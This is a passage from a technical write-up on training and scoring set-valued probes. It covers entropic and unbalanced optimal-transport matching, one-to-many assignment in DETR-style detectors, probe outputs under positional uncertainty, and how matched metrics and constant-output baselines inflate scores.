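$$d=\frac{D}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{D\,d}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

If ε is at least D²/2, the only solution is d = 0. For A at 0.40 and B at 0.70, that limit is 0.045:

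| Temperature | Where the outputs settle |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.400 and 0.700 |
| 0.02 | 0.404 and 0.696 |
| 0.04 | 0.467 and 0.633 |
| 0.045 or more | both at 0.550 |

Squared error in stored order produces the same midpoint. *Sinkhorn Divergences for Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2019) calls the effect entropic bias and notes that, for squared distance and infinite temperature, the best fit is a single point at the mean of the targets. The usual remedy is to subtract half the entropic loss for matching the outputs with themselves and half the entropic loss for matching the objects with themselves. Subtracting the first term favours spread-out outputs. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) demonstrates this on a cloud of points with a two-cluster target. At a high temperature, the uncorrected loss pulls the points towards the centre, while the corrected loss keeps both clusters.

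The limit D²/2 is also a rough guide for choosing the temperature. At ε = 0.02, two objects closer than 0.20 will merge unless they differ in some other property that adds to the cost. If a scene contains both close and distant objects, one temperature can be too high for the close ones and needlessly low for the distant ones. *APML* (2025), a loss for reconstructing 3D point clouds, adjusts the sharpness of the assignment based on local distances.

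Lowering the temperature doesn't help if two outputs are exactly equal. Their rows in the cost matrix are the same, so they receive the same weights and the same average target, whereas the Hungarian algorithm would assign them to different objects. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs*, identify this inability to break ties as a weakness of Slot Attention, which in effect performs one round of Sinkhorn scaling to divide the image among its slots. They also found that gradients vanish at low temperatures, a problem that arises when training has to backpropagate through the weights to learn the costs. A probe's loss can treat the weights as fixed, and its gradient then approaches the Hungarian one at low temperatures.

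### Does softening help?

De Plaen and colleagues replaced DETR's Hungarian matching with the entropic version and left the rest of the loss unchanged. They trained it on Color Boxes, a set of 4,800 synthetic images with up to 30 coloured rectangles each. They also tried Deformable DETR, a successor that learns faster, on Color Boxes and COCO.

| Detector and images | Matching | Epochs | Average precision |
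| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DETR, Color Boxes | Hungarian | 300 | 50.9 |
| DETR, Color Boxes | Hungarian | 150 | 45.3 |
| DETR, Color Boxes | Entropic | 150 | 50.3 |
| Deformable DETR, Color Boxes | Hungarian | 50 | 64.0 |
| Deformable DETR, Color Boxes | Entropic | 50 | 63.5 |
| Deformable DETR, COCO | Hungarian | 50 | 44.5 |
| Deformable DETR, COCO | Entropic | 50 | 44.2 |

Entropic matching let DETR reach nearly the same precision in half the time, but it didn't help Deformable DETR. In one image from the appendix with two objects, Hungarian matching used DETR's outputs 4 and 49 at epoch 25, 8 and 1 at epoch 26, and 99 and 1 at epoch 27. The entropic weights were more consistent between epochs, and by epoch 125 they were practically one-to-one. De Plaen and colleagues also saw no speed-up when training DETR on COCO, and they conclude that the benefit may be limited to DETR on small datasets.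 They suggest reducing the entropy during training, because it seems to help early on but not in fine-tuning.

*GEKey* (2026), which learns keypoints on 3D shapes, reports almost the opposite. The Sinkhorn loss made optimisation more stable, but the Hungarian loss improved the overlap score faster in the early epochs, so the paper uses Hungarian matching for its main results. The Sinkhorn loss's weaker pull on outputs that are still close together could explain its slower early improvement, although the paper doesn't test this.

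Speed is not a reason to switch a probe from the Hungarian algorithm to Sinkhorn's algorithm. Sinkhorn's runs well on graphics processors, and De Plaen and colleagues measured a speed-up of more than 50 times for thousands of outputs, but for 100 outputs it took 2.6 milliseconds longer than the Hungarian algorithm.

Soft matching can include presence scores. *Optimal transport unlocks end-to-end learning for single-molecule localization* (2025) uses the entropic transport cost as its training loss, with a cost matrix that covers both position and detection. In the ideal solution, each molecule has one output with the right position and a score near 1, and the remaining outputs have scores near 0. But if two similar outputs each split their weight equally between the same object and padding, cross-entropy trains both presence scores towards 0.5, which is the usual threshold.

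A probe whose assignments keep switching could be trained with a soft assignment first and the Hungarian loss afterwards. The soft assignment would give it steadier targets early on, and finishing with the Hungarian loss would avoid a bias towards the midpoint in the final predictions and leave no duplicates to remove. This adds one more setting, which has to be the same for every model in a comparison.

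### Relaxing the "use each once" rule

Unbalanced transport replaces the requirement that each row and column add up to 1 with penalties:

$$\min_{P\ge 0}\; \sum_{k,m} P_{km}C_{km}-\varepsilon H(P)+\tau_1\sum_k D(r_k)+\tau_2\sum_m D(s_m), \qquad D(x)=x\log x-x+1.$$

Here r is the total weight that an output gives and s is the total that an object receives. D is zero at 1 and grows as its argument moves away from 1 in either direction. When both τ values are very large, the problem reduces to ordinary transport. The scaling algorithm raises the row factors to the power τ₁/(τ₁ + ε) and the column factors to the power τ₂/(τ₂ + ε), so setting either τ to zero turns off the corresponding scaling.

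If τ₁ is very large and τ₂ is zero, only the rows are scaled. This gives the second line of the Sinkhorn table, where 73% of p1's weight and 95% of p2's go to A. As the temperature falls, both outputs go entirely to A, and B is left unmatched. If τ₁ is zero and τ₂ is very large, each object is matched to its nearest output, which is p1 for both. These two extremes are the two halves of the Chamfer loss. In the first, the cost of "no object" acts as a cut-off. If it is 0.25, p2 goes to "no object" because it is 0.30 from A.

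De Plaen and colleagues varied τ₂ in SSD, an older detector that adjusts 8,732 fixed starting boxes. They scored it on Color Boxes with and without non-maximum suppression, the clean-up of duplicate boxes:

| τ₂ | Average precision with clean-up | Average precision without clean-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 (near nearest-neighbour) | 51.1 | 25.3 |
| 0.1 | 50.9 | 35.9 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 44.3 |
| 10 | 48.0 | 44.9 |
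| Unlimited (near one-to-one) | 48.1 | 45.2 |

Nearest-neighbour matching was three points better with clean-up but 20 points worse without it, because many boxes had been trained to predict the same object. SSD matches objects to its fixed starting boxes rather than to its predictions, so its assignments don't change during training. The differences therefore come from how many boxes share an object, not from how stable the assignments are.

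A probe whose outputs are reported without clean-up should stay close to one-to-one matching. Lowering τ₂ allows a distant object to go unmatched, which could be useful if some labels are wrong but could also hide a failure to decode that object.

### Several outputs for each object

Ouyang-Zhang, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *NMS Strikes Back*, tested whether DETR-family detectors need one-to-one matching. They kept Deformable DETR's architecture and assigned each starting box to the object it overlapped most, if the overlap was large enough. One object could have several boxes, so non-maximum suppression removed the duplicates at the end. Average precision on COCO after 12 epochs rose from 47.7 to 48.7. Limiting each object to four boxes, so that large objects didn't dominate the loss, raised it to 50.2.

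This comparison changes two things at once, since the assignment uses overlap instead of the loss and also lets objects share. A smaller version of the detector helps separate them:

| Assignment | Average precision |
| --- | --- |
| One-to-one, by loss | 43.2 |
| By overlap, at most 1 box per object | 46.1 |
| By overlap, at most 4 boxes per object | 47.9 |
| By overlap, no limit | 46.5 |

More than half of the gain appears with only one box per object. The separation is imperfect because the limit applies only to the detector's second stage. The first stage, which proposes the boxes, could still assign several per object. In another test, Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues kept loss matching but repeated each object B times in the cost matrix, so that each object was matched to exactly B outputs. Using B = 4 in both stages raised precision from 43.2 to 45.8. With B = 8 in the second stage only,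 it fell to 43.0.

Their tests of smaller heads are the most relevant to probes. Cutting the decoder, the part that produces the outputs, from six layers to one lowered the one-to-one version's score from 43.2 to 28.9, but the one-to-many version's only from 46.5 to 44.6. Removing the attention between outputs lowered the one-to-one score to 34.7 and didn't hurt the one-to-many version. One-to-one training requires a single output to report each object, which is hard to coordinate when outputs can't exchange information. One-to-many training lets several outputs report the same object, and the clean-up step removes the duplicates.

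A probe that makes a separate prediction from every token of a grid has the same difficulty, because a large object covers many tokens and all of them may describe it well, so one-to-many assignment suits it. A head on slots needs one-to-many assignment less if each object has its own slot. An MLP that reads a mixed vector computes all its outputs from the same hidden layers, so it can learn to divide the objects among its outputs. Giving it four outputs per object would also make its output layer four times as large.

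Removing the duplicates afterwards affects what the probe's score means. A probe that predicts only centres has no boxes to compare, so the program must merge outputs within some distance r of each other. With r = 0.05, a probe that correctly reports objects at 0.20, 0.22 and 0.90 is left with two objects. A smaller r would keep the close pair separate but might leave several copies of an object whose outputs scatter more widely. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in photographs of crowds, where an overlap threshold of 0.5 works poorly even though it works on COCO. Using the same r for two world models may favour one of them for reasons unrelated to what its state contains. It is safer to choose r for each model on validation scenes and to report it with the score.

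### Repeated matching rounds in ASPIRE

*ASPIRE*, the saddle-point predictor, runs the Hungarian algorithm in rounds. Each round matches the remaining outputs against the full list of targets, and the process stops after four rounds or when no outputs are left. With 96 outputs, two targets lead to eight matched outputs, while 43 targets use up all 96 in three rounds.

Matching in rounds, unlike repeating each target in one large cost matrix, leaves the first round identical to ordinary one-to-one matching. In the scene with A at 0.40, B at 0.70 and three outputs, the first round pairs p1 with A and p3 with B, as before. The second round pairs p2 with A, which gives p2 a position gradient it would otherwise lack.

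The loss adds the average error of the first round to half the average error of all later rounds. Because the averages are separate, a later pair doesn't always count half as much as a first-round pair. In the three-output scene, the only later pair counts as much as each of the two first-round pairs. With 96 outputs and 16 targets, about the average in ASPIRE's data, a later pair counts a sixth as much as a first-round pair.

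| Matching rounds | Known saddle points found | Force calculations per configuration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 74.09% | 87,688 |
| 4 | 76.13% | 75,768 |

The two-point gain was measured on 50 test configurations, so it may be partly chance. With saddle points weighted by how often the corresponding event occurs, the two versions were almost equal, at 87.28% and 87.34%.

Duplicates do little harm in this application because a physical search refines every output, and outputs that reach the same saddle point count as one. A duplicate only wastes computation, whereas for a probe it would be an extra object. ASPIRE's matching loss doesn't train a presence score. Instead, ASPIRE freezes the trained predictor and fits a small MLP that estimates which outputs are close to a real saddle point. A probe could similarly learn positions with repeated rounds and presence in a second stage. If that second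 stage used one-to-one matching, the head could learn to give the copies low presence scores, provided it can tell them apart.

### Training without a matching algorithm

*Beyond Hungarian*, published in March 2026, replaces the matching algorithm with a small network. One MLP encodes the true objects and another encodes the detector's outputs. Cross-attention then gives each object a weight for every output, and each object's weights add up to 1. One loss multiplies these weights by the cost matrix, which trains the network to give more weight to outputs that are already close to the object. A second loss trains the detector using only the stronger weights. For each output, the method discards weights smaller than half of that output's largest weight, then rescales each object's remaining weights to add up to 1.

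The researchers trained Deformable DETR on COCO for 20 epochs with each method:

| Objects | Average precision, Hungarian | Average precision, learned weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 25.4 | 26.1 |
| Small | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Medium | 28.5 | 29.1 |
| Large | 37.1 | 41.3 |

The assignment step took 25 milliseconds instead of 53 for a batch of 32 images, even though only the 25 includes the backward pass. The paper gives one timing for all object sizes.

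The improvement for large objects seems fairly robust, since precision for them was at least 39.2 in every variant tested. The overall gain is less convincing, because halving the weight of the first loss lowered precision to 25.2, and doubling it gave 25.4, no better than Hungarian matching. The baseline is also weak. The Deformable DETR that Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues started from reached 43.2 in 12 epochs, although theirs was a two-stage version. Learned weights may help a detector early in training without improving a fully trained one.

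So far, this method offers little benefit for training probes. The Hungarian algorithm is already fast with ten outputs, and the extra network could easily be larger than the probe. That network receives the true labels, but they affect only the loss, so the probe can't copy them into its answer. Duplicates and missed objects are a bigger concern. Each object's weights add up to 1, but nothing limits the total weight an output receives, so two similar objects can share one output, as they can when each object is matched to its nearest output. The published loss also has no term that trains surplus outputs to predict "no object", so one would have to be added before a probe's presence scores could be used to count objects.

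## What the probe outputs when the state leaves the objects uncertain

If the frozen state leaves an object's position open, no assignment rule can enable a probe to determine it. Suppose a ball has rolled behind one of two boxes, at positions 0.2 and 0.8, and the camera didn't show which. A good world model would represent both possibilities. The probe's training data contain only one true position per scene, 0.2 in half of these scenes and 0.8 in the other half. Because the state is the same in all of them, the probe must give the same outputs for each, and training moves those outputs toward the lowest average loss. With a single output and squared error, the loss is lowest at 0.5, where there is never a ball.

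### The best answer under matched squared error

Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026), in *ACTION-BED*, derive the best answer for sets of several objects. They train networks that choose where to take measurements and then estimate the positions of two hidden signal sources. The sources have no order, so the plain average of the possible lists puts both at the same point, as with squared error in stored order. Under matched squared error, the best answer is instead the average of the possible sets after each has been aligned to the answer itself:

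$$\hat Y=\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y\,P_{\hat Y}(Y)\;\big|\;h\,\big].$$

Here h is the network's input, Y is a possible set, and P is the reordering that pairs the objects in Y with the outputs with the lowest matching loss. The condition follows from the gradient, in which each possible set pulls every output towards its paired object. At the best answer, these pulls cancel. Because the answer appears on both sides of the condition, it can be computed by starting from a guess, aligning the possible sets to it, averaging them to get the next guess, and repeating.

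For positions on a line, sorting each possible set and then averaging the sorted lists gives the estimate directly (Semerjian, 2025, *Some observations on the ambivalent role of symmetries in Bayesian inference problems*). Researchers who track aircraft and other targets had already studied this kind of estimate. Explicit solutions exist only for one-dimensional positions, according to *A geometrical look at MOSPA Estimation using Transportation Theory* (Lipsa and Guerriero, 2016).

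By this formula, the best answer can misplace a ball whose position the state holds exactly. Suppose one ball is visible at 0.4 and an identical ball is hidden at 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. The sorted sets are (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8), so the best answer is (0.3, 0.6), with an average squared error of 0.05. Placing the visible ball correctly at 0.4 and the other at 0.5 gives a higher error, 0.07. If the balls had different colours, and colour dominated the cost matrix, the probe would output 0.4 for the visible one.

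Training on absolute error instead of squared error moves the output toward the median instead of the mean. Suppose the hidden ball is at 0.2 with probability 0.7 and at 0.8 with probability 0.3. A single output trained on squared error goes to 0.38, while one trained on absolute error goes to 0.2 and doesn't reflect the possibility that the ball is at 0.8.

Rossa and colleagues also trained with a loss that adds the logarithm of each squared error, which strongly rewards very small errors. For a ball that is equally likely to be behind either box, an output at 0.2 has twice the squared error of one at 0.5, on average, but a much lower logarithmic loss (−7.2 against −2.3). For two of their baselines, DAD and ALINE, they froze the part that chooses measurements and then trained a separate readout network with each loss. Both losses used one-to-one matching, and lower is better in both columns:

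| Frozen measurement policy | Readout trained on | Squared error (in units of 10⁻²) | Logarithmic loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAD | Squared error | 5.6 | −6.35 |
| DAD | Logarithmic loss | 10.7 | −6.58 |
| ALINE | Squared error | 0.21 | −7.58 |
| ALINE | Logarithmic loss | 0.81 | −8.11 |

Within each pair, the measurements carry the same information, but changing the loss doubles or nearly quadruples the squared error. These readouts take raw measurements as input instead of a world model's state, but the set-up is otherwise very close to an MLP probe.

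### Averaging the alternatives or listing them

A probe with presence scores can also list both positions. Take the single hidden ball again, a probe with two outputs, and *ProbeAct*'s loss, in which β is the weight on the presence terms:

| Answer | Position cost | Presence cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One output at 0.5 with presence 1, the other with presence 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
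| Outputs at 0.2 and 0.8 with presence 0.5 each | 0 | 2β log 2 | 1.39β |

Listing gives the lower loss when β is below 0.065. No other answer has a lower loss than the better of these two. If the matching uses the same output for both positions of the ball, the best place for that output is the midpoint. If it uses a different output for each position, both outputs can match their positions exactly, and the best presence score for each is 0.5.

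For two equally likely positions a distance D apart, averaging costs D²/4, so the probe does better to list them only if D is greater than about 2.35√β:

| β | Distance below which averaging is cheaper |
| --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 2.35 |

In a scene of length 1, a probe with β = 1 will always average the possible positions. If positions are in metres, converting them to centimetres raises the threshold for β from 0.065 to about 650. Training may also miss the lower-loss answer, because each answer is a local minimum. Once one output is at the midpoint with a presence score near 1, the other is never matched to the ball and gets no position gradient.

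Listing both candidates makes the count unreliable, as it is when two slots hold the same ball, because both scores are at the usual threshold of 0.5. DETR's weight of 0.1 on empty outputs reduces the loss from listing further, to 0.34β, but it raises both scores well above the threshold, so both candidates are counted.

The way a loss penalises wrong counts can make the report of one object depend on the probability of an unrelated one. *Spooky effect in optimal OSPA estimation and how GOSPA solves it* (García-Fernández and Svensson, 2019) shows this for OSPA, an error measure from target tracking that matches objects one-to-one, adds a penalty for each surplus or missing object, and divides by the larger of the two counts. In the paper's example, there may be one target in Madrid and another in Liverpool, each with probability 0.4, and the best answer under OSPA lists both. If new evidence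 raises Liverpool's probability to 0.9, the best answer lists only Liverpool, and if it lowers Liverpool's probability to 0.3, the best answer lists neither. GOSPA is a variant that doesn't divide by the count and adds the same penalty for each missed or false object. When the possible positions are known and far apart, the best answer under GOSPA lists exactly those objects whose probability exceeds 0.5.

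Dividing each scene's loss by its number of true objects pushes the best presence score for an uncertain object below its probability. For an object with probability 0.5, the best score would be 0.33 if one other object is certainly present and 0.47 if nine others are. *ProbeAct*'s loss avoids this problem because it adds up the presence terms without dividing by the object count.

### Polygons and digits

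Zhang, Burghouts and Snoek, whose point-cloud and CLEVR results are covered under the Chamfer loss, also tested two tasks in which the input does not determine the answer. In one, the input is a number n and the target is the corners of a regular polygon with n sides, with a fixed centre and radius but a random rotation. In the other, the input is "one" or "seven" and the target is a cloud of points in the shape of that digit, in one of several writing styles. These networks were trained from scratch, but their input resembles a frozen state that does not determine the set, because it contains no information about the rotation or style that training could extract.

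| Training method | Polygons: Hungarian loss (10⁻⁵) | Digits: Chamfer loss (10⁻⁵) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chamfer loss | 1195.0 | 2.4 |
| Hungarian loss | 14.8 | 48.0 |
| Density estimation | 8.8 | 1.8 |

The Chamfer-trained network drew polygons with the wrong number of corners, while the Hungarian-trained one drew plausible polygons but implausible digits. Zhang, Burghouts and Snoek attribute both failures to interpolation between possible sets.

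One-to-one matching seems to work on polygons because their aligned average is still a polygon. For a square with a random rotation, each output averages the corner nearest to it over a quarter turn, which gives another square with its corners 10% closer to the centre. Polygons with more corners shrink less. Digits are harder because the writing styles differ in shape and in number of points. When only one style has a particular stroke, one-to-one matching probably pairs the points on it with distant points in another style, or with the zero vectors that pad the smaller sets, so the averages don't lie on any stroke. The Chamfer loss doesn't force such pairs.

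The size of the gaps warrants some caution because the paper scores each dataset with only one loss, chosen to agree with how the pictures look. In both cases, the better of the two baselines was trained on that loss. The density method was trained on neither loss and scored best on both datasets. Zhang, Burghouts and Snoek call the experiment simplified and leave open whether the advantage carries over to real problems.

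### Scoring a distribution over sets

Their density method trains a network to judge whole sets. The network receives the input x and a candidate set Y and returns a single number, the energy E, which defines a probability

$$P(Y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(-E(x,Y))}{Z(x)}.$$

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and computing it would require a sum over every possible set. The training program avoids this by lowering the energy of the true set and raising the energy of a set that the model generates. It generates this set by starting from random points and repeatedly moving them towards lower energy, adding a little noise at each step. Prediction works in the same way, but adds noise only in the first 80% of the steps. Repeated runs on the same input produced polygons with different rotations rather than an average of them.

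This method needs no matching, but reliable samples take many steps, and each step adds to the running time in both training and prediction. The sampler also omits a correction that would guarantee the right long-run frequencies, so if 70 of 100 runs put the ball behind the left box, the model's probability for that box may not be 70%. An energy network would also be a large probe, so it might work out the objects itself instead of reading them from the state.

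The set-probability loss of Hess and colleagues stays closer to an ordinary probe. Each output has a presence probability r and a distribution p over positions, and the likelihood of a set adds up the probabilities of all the ways in which the outputs could have produced it. For one object at y and two outputs, this is

$$r_1\,p_1(y)\,(1-r_2)+r_2\,p_2(y)\,(1-r_1).$$

The loss is the negative log-likelihood. With Gaussian position distributions, the best single output for the hidden ball is centred at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and its loss is 0.21. Two outputs at 0.2 and 0.8, each with presence 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.02, have a loss of −1.61. Two outputs have the lower loss whenever their standard deviation is below about 0.12, a fifth of the distance between the boxes. This loss has no weight β to choose, and changing units adds the same constant to both losses, so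 the comparison stays the same. Alternatives that are close together relative to their widths still merge into one output, but its wider distribution records the uncertainty. Hess and colleagues saw something similar in DETR, which after training with this loss tended to give one box with slightly more uncertainty where it had given several confident ones.

Independent outputs still can't represent that there is exactly one ball. With two presence probabilities of 0.5, the probe assigns 25% probability to no ball and 25% to two balls.

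Computing the full sum also takes a lot of compute, because the number of assignments grows faster than exponentially with the number of objects. Hess and colleagues approximate the sum with the 25 most likely assignments when they score a detector. In training they use only the most likely one, because they found this more stable. A probe trained this way would again learn from a single hard matching.

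Training on a likelihood does not guarantee a good likelihood either. *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors* (2021) describes pitfalls in using it for box positions and explores the energy score, which takes the whole predicted distribution into account, not only its value at the true position. (The energy score is unrelated to energy networks.) Hess and colleagues' measurements support this concern for DETR. Its penalty under their set likelihood was 120.3 after training with the energy score, 124.2 after training with the set likelihood, and 152.1 after training with an ordinary likelihood for each box. For the other two detectors, training with the set likelihood gave the lowest penalty.

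Wen and Deng (2026), in *SeeGroup*, use a cheaper likelihood for photographs of transparent objects, where a single pixel can show a bottle, its back wall and the table behind it. Each pixel therefore has an unordered set of depths. Their network predicts an intensity function Λ, whose value at a depth is the expected number of surfaces per unit of depth there. The loss for true depths d₁ to dₘ is

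$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log \Lambda(d_i),\qquad \Lambda(x)=\max_j \frac{1}{2b_j}\exp\!\left(-\frac{|x-c_j|}{b_j}\right),$$

where each component j has a centre c and a width b. The order of the depths makes no difference to the sum, and the program needs no matching algorithm.

This loss doesn't penalise components far from every true depth, so Wen and Deng add a second term that compares each component with its nearest true depth. If all the widths are equal, the two terms together amount to a Chamfer loss with a smaller weight, 0.1, on the second direction. Predicting too many layers remains a common failure. For example, the network may split the back of a glass bottle in two. In a test of how often the network ranks four points correctly by depth, replacing absolute error with the likelihood raised accuracy from 57.0% to 68.4%, and adding the second term raised it to 69.0%.

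For the hidden ball, this loss is lower with one component at each box than with both at the midpoint, since the second term is the same either way. But two visible balls would produce the same two peaks. In a true intensity, each peak would have half as much area for the hidden ball as for two visible balls, whereas each of Wen and Deng's components always has an area of 1. A probe with this loss would need an adjustable area for each component before its peaks could distinguish two balls from one ball with two possible positions.

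### Reading a blurred output

An output of 0.5 could therefore come from a state that records both possible positions or from one that has lost the ball's position. The researcher can get a first indication of which from the probe's errors, without retraining. If the true positions in scenes with similar states lie about 0.3 to either side of the output, with almost none in between, the probe is averaging two alternatives. Retraining on the same frozen states with a lower β, or with a likelihood, should then move the outputs to 0.2 and 0.8.

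But the probe can output two clear alternatives even if the world model wasn't keeping track of both. A likelihood-trained probe learns how the true positions are distributed among scenes with the same state. If the state records only where the boxes are, the probe can still learn from its labels that a missing ball is always behind one of them. A better test keeps the boxes in place and varies the evidence about where the ball went. For example, the ball could roll left before it disappears in some scenes and right in others. If the probabilities for the two boxes shift accordingly in scenes the probe hasn't seen, the state must contain information about which way the ball rolled.

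## Scoring a set-valued probe: matching at test time and the right baseline

After training, the researcher scores the probe's outputs on new scenes. This requires matching again, because an output can be right or wrong only in relation to a particular object. The matching rule used for scoring can differ from the one in the training loss. It doesn't change the probe, but it strongly affects the reported score, and it often gives credit to a probe whose outputs don't depend on its input.

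### Several figures from one set of outputs

Suppose a scene has three objects, and a probe has ten outputs, all with presence scores above the threshold. Three outputs describe the three objects correctly, and the other seven describe nothing in the scene.

Matched accuracy is the share of pairs with the right category when outputs are paired one-to-one with objects. If a probe correctly reports all three objects in an input but also reports seven that aren't there, its matched accuracy is 100%, because the seven surplus outputs belong to no pair. Its precision, the share of reported objects that are correct, is 30%. Its set-size error, the number of reported objects minus the true number, is +7.

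For numerical properties the usual figure is matched R²,

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_m (\hat y_{\sigma(m)}-y_m)^2}{\sum_m (y_m-\bar y)^2},$$

where σ(m) is the output paired with object m, the sums run over all objects in the test scenes, and ȳ is their average. Surplus outputs don't enter this formula either.

Average precision also depends on how the presence scores rank the outputs. The program sorts the outputs from all test scenes by presence score and goes down the list. After each output, it computes the precision so far and the recall, which is the share of all true objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. For the scene above it can be anything from 30% to 100%:

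| Measure | Correct outputs have the highest presence scores | Correct outputs have the lowest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 30% | 30% |
| Set-size error | +7 | +7 |
| Average precision | 100% | 30% |

Matched accuracy can be averaged over scenes or pooled over objects. Suppose a probe gets the only object in one scene right, and three of the nine objects in another. Averaging over scenes gives 67%, while pooling the objects gives 40%.

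If the seven surplus outputs had been copies of the correct ones, a nearest-neighbour score would also have been perfect. *NoRA* (2026), a benchmark in which models propose sets of actions for first-person video clips, scores the same proposals in two ways. The default score compares each proposed action with the most similar reference action, and each reference action with the most similar proposal. The stricter score pairs proposed and reference actions one-to-one. Every system scored lower on it, but some low-scoring systems lost less than higher-scoring ones. For most systems, largely the same clips were still easy or hard under both scores.

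Some protocols deliberately ignore surplus outputs. *EditCLEVR* (2026) uses pairs of scenes that differ by one edit, such as a changed object, to test whether a model's representation reflects the edit. It matches predicted objects to true ones by the overlap of their regions and ignores unused slots and extra proposals. Its measures of the edited object's properties also require an overlap of at least 0.5 in both scenes. This is reasonable for measuring how well a model represents the objects it finds, but as with the discard rule in *When Slots Compete*, a weak model may then be scored only on easy cases. *EditCLEVR* partly addresses this by reporting additional results that use the true masks to select image features, so that every object counts for every model.

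### Average precision on CLEVR

Many papers on sets of objects report average precision on CLEVR. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) takes this metric from the earlier work on DSPN. An output counts as correct if the scene contains an object with the same shape, material, colour and size within a chosen distance. Coordinates run from −3 to 3, so a distance of 0.25 is about 4% of the scene's width.

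All four attributes have to be right at once, so a probe that got each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all four right only 81% of the time.

The code that Google Research (2024) published for this test uses the Hungarian algorithm for training but not for scoring. The scoring function takes the outputs in order of presence score and compares each with the nearest object that has the same four attributes. The first output matched to an object counts as correct, and any later one counts as a false detection. Duplicate outputs therefore lower this score, but they don't lower matched accuracy.

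This greedy rule can also reject an output that one-to-one matching would accept. Suppose two identical red balls are at 0.40 and 0.70 on a line, the outputs are at 0.50 and 0.54, and the distance limit is 0.25. Both outputs are closer to the ball at 0.40, so the second counts as a duplicate, although it is only 0.16 from the other ball and no other output is matched to that ball. For identical objects, position affects the score even without a distance limit.

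*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Mixture Module* (Kirilenko, Vorobyov and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the distance limit matters. Its module resembles Slot Attention, but each slot also records the spread of the image features it covers around their average. The first three rows of the table come from Locatello and colleagues, and the rest come from Kirilenko, Vorobyov and colleagues. SA-MESH is a variant of Slot Attention, and iDSPN is a later version of DSPN. All these networks were trained end to end, so the figures don't describe probes on frozen states.

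| Model | No limit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP in place of Slot Attention | 19.8 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| DSPN, 10 steps | 72.8 | 59.2 | 39.0 | 12.4 | 1.3 | – |
| Slot Attention, original | 94.3 | 86.7 | 56.0 | 10.8 | 0.9 | – |
| Slot Attention, retrained | 97.1 | 94.5 | 88.3 | 62.5 | 23.6 | 4.6 |
| SA-MESH | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 47.6 | 12.5 |
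| iDSPN | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 76.9 | 32.3 |
| Slot Mixture Module | 99.4 | 99.3 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 92.1 | 47.3 |

Without a distance limit, the last four models score within 2.3 points of one another, but with a limit of 0.125 their scores range from 23.6 to 92.1. The original Slot Attention is 21.5 points ahead of the ten-step DSPN without a limit, but 1.6 points behind it with a limit of 0.25. That 1.6-point gap is well within the variation between seeds.

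The two rows for Slot Attention are the most useful for anyone who trains probes, because they differ only in the model's training and settings. Kirilenko and colleagues scaled the coordinates to run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. They let gradients flow only through the last round of slot refinement, used five rounds in training and seven in testing instead of three, and changed the learning-rate schedule. Average precision rose from 10.8 to 62.5 at a limit of 0.25, but by only 2.8 points without a limit.

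The table doesn't separate the effects of these changes, but the coordinate scale is probably an important one. Doubling the range makes small position errors, which the loss squares, count four times as much relative to the other attributes. Locatello and colleagues had already tested larger scales, which improved average precision at small distances but sometimes made predictions of the other attributes worse. They also found that mistakes become more common as scenes get more crowded, and that extra refinement rounds at test time help mainly in those scenes. The same model will therefore score lower on a test set with more objects per scene.

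A probe has the same settings. If one team trains its probe on coordinates from 0 to 1 and another on coordinates from −1 to 1, readers could easily mistake the gap between their scores for a difference between the world models.

### The score of a probe that ignores its input

A matched score compares each output with an object that the program picked because the two fit well, so even outputs that are the same for every input can score surprisingly well.

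Place M objects independently and uniformly on a line from 0 to 1, and let a probe give the same M positions for every scene. The pairing with the lowest total squared error follows the order along the line, so it always compares output k with the k-th object from the left. The best constant for that output is the average position of the k-th object, k/(M + 1). With two objects, the best outputs are 1/3 and 2/3. The error that remains for output k is the variance of the k-th position,

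$$\frac{k\,(M+1-k)}{(M+1)^2(M+2)},$$

and its average over all k is 1/(6(M + 1)). A single random position has a variance of 1/12, so

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{1/\big(6(M+1)\big)}{1/12} = \frac{M-1}{M+1}.$$

This is 0 for one object, as it should be, but 0.33 for two and 0.67 for five. So a probe that has learned nothing about the scenes can explain two thirds of the variation in the positions of five objects.

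Fixed-order matching gives the same value on the coordinate used for sorting, because it also matches output k to the k-th object from the left. On a second coordinate independent of the first, constant outputs get an R² of 0.

Categories benefit in the same way. Suppose two objects are each red or blue with equal probability, and colour alone decides the pairing. A probe that always answers "one red, one blue" is fully right when the colours differ, which is half the time, and half right when they are the same. Its matched accuracy is 75%, while a probe that answers "red" twice gets the expected 50%. Both kinds of credit grow with the number of objects:

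| Objects | Matched R² of the best constant outputs | Matched accuracy on a fair two-way attribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.33 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 81% |
| 6 | 0.71 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 88% |

These values assume that the property being scored determines the pairing by itself. If position determines the pairing and colour is independent of position, constant outputs score 50% on colour again. The baseline for each property therefore depends on the weights in the matching cost, so a baseline from another paper may not apply.

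Surplus outputs raise the baseline further if the matching ignores presence. With one object and K outputs spaced evenly along the line, the nearest output is at most 1/(2K) away, and matched R² is 1 − 1/K², or 0.99 for ten outputs.

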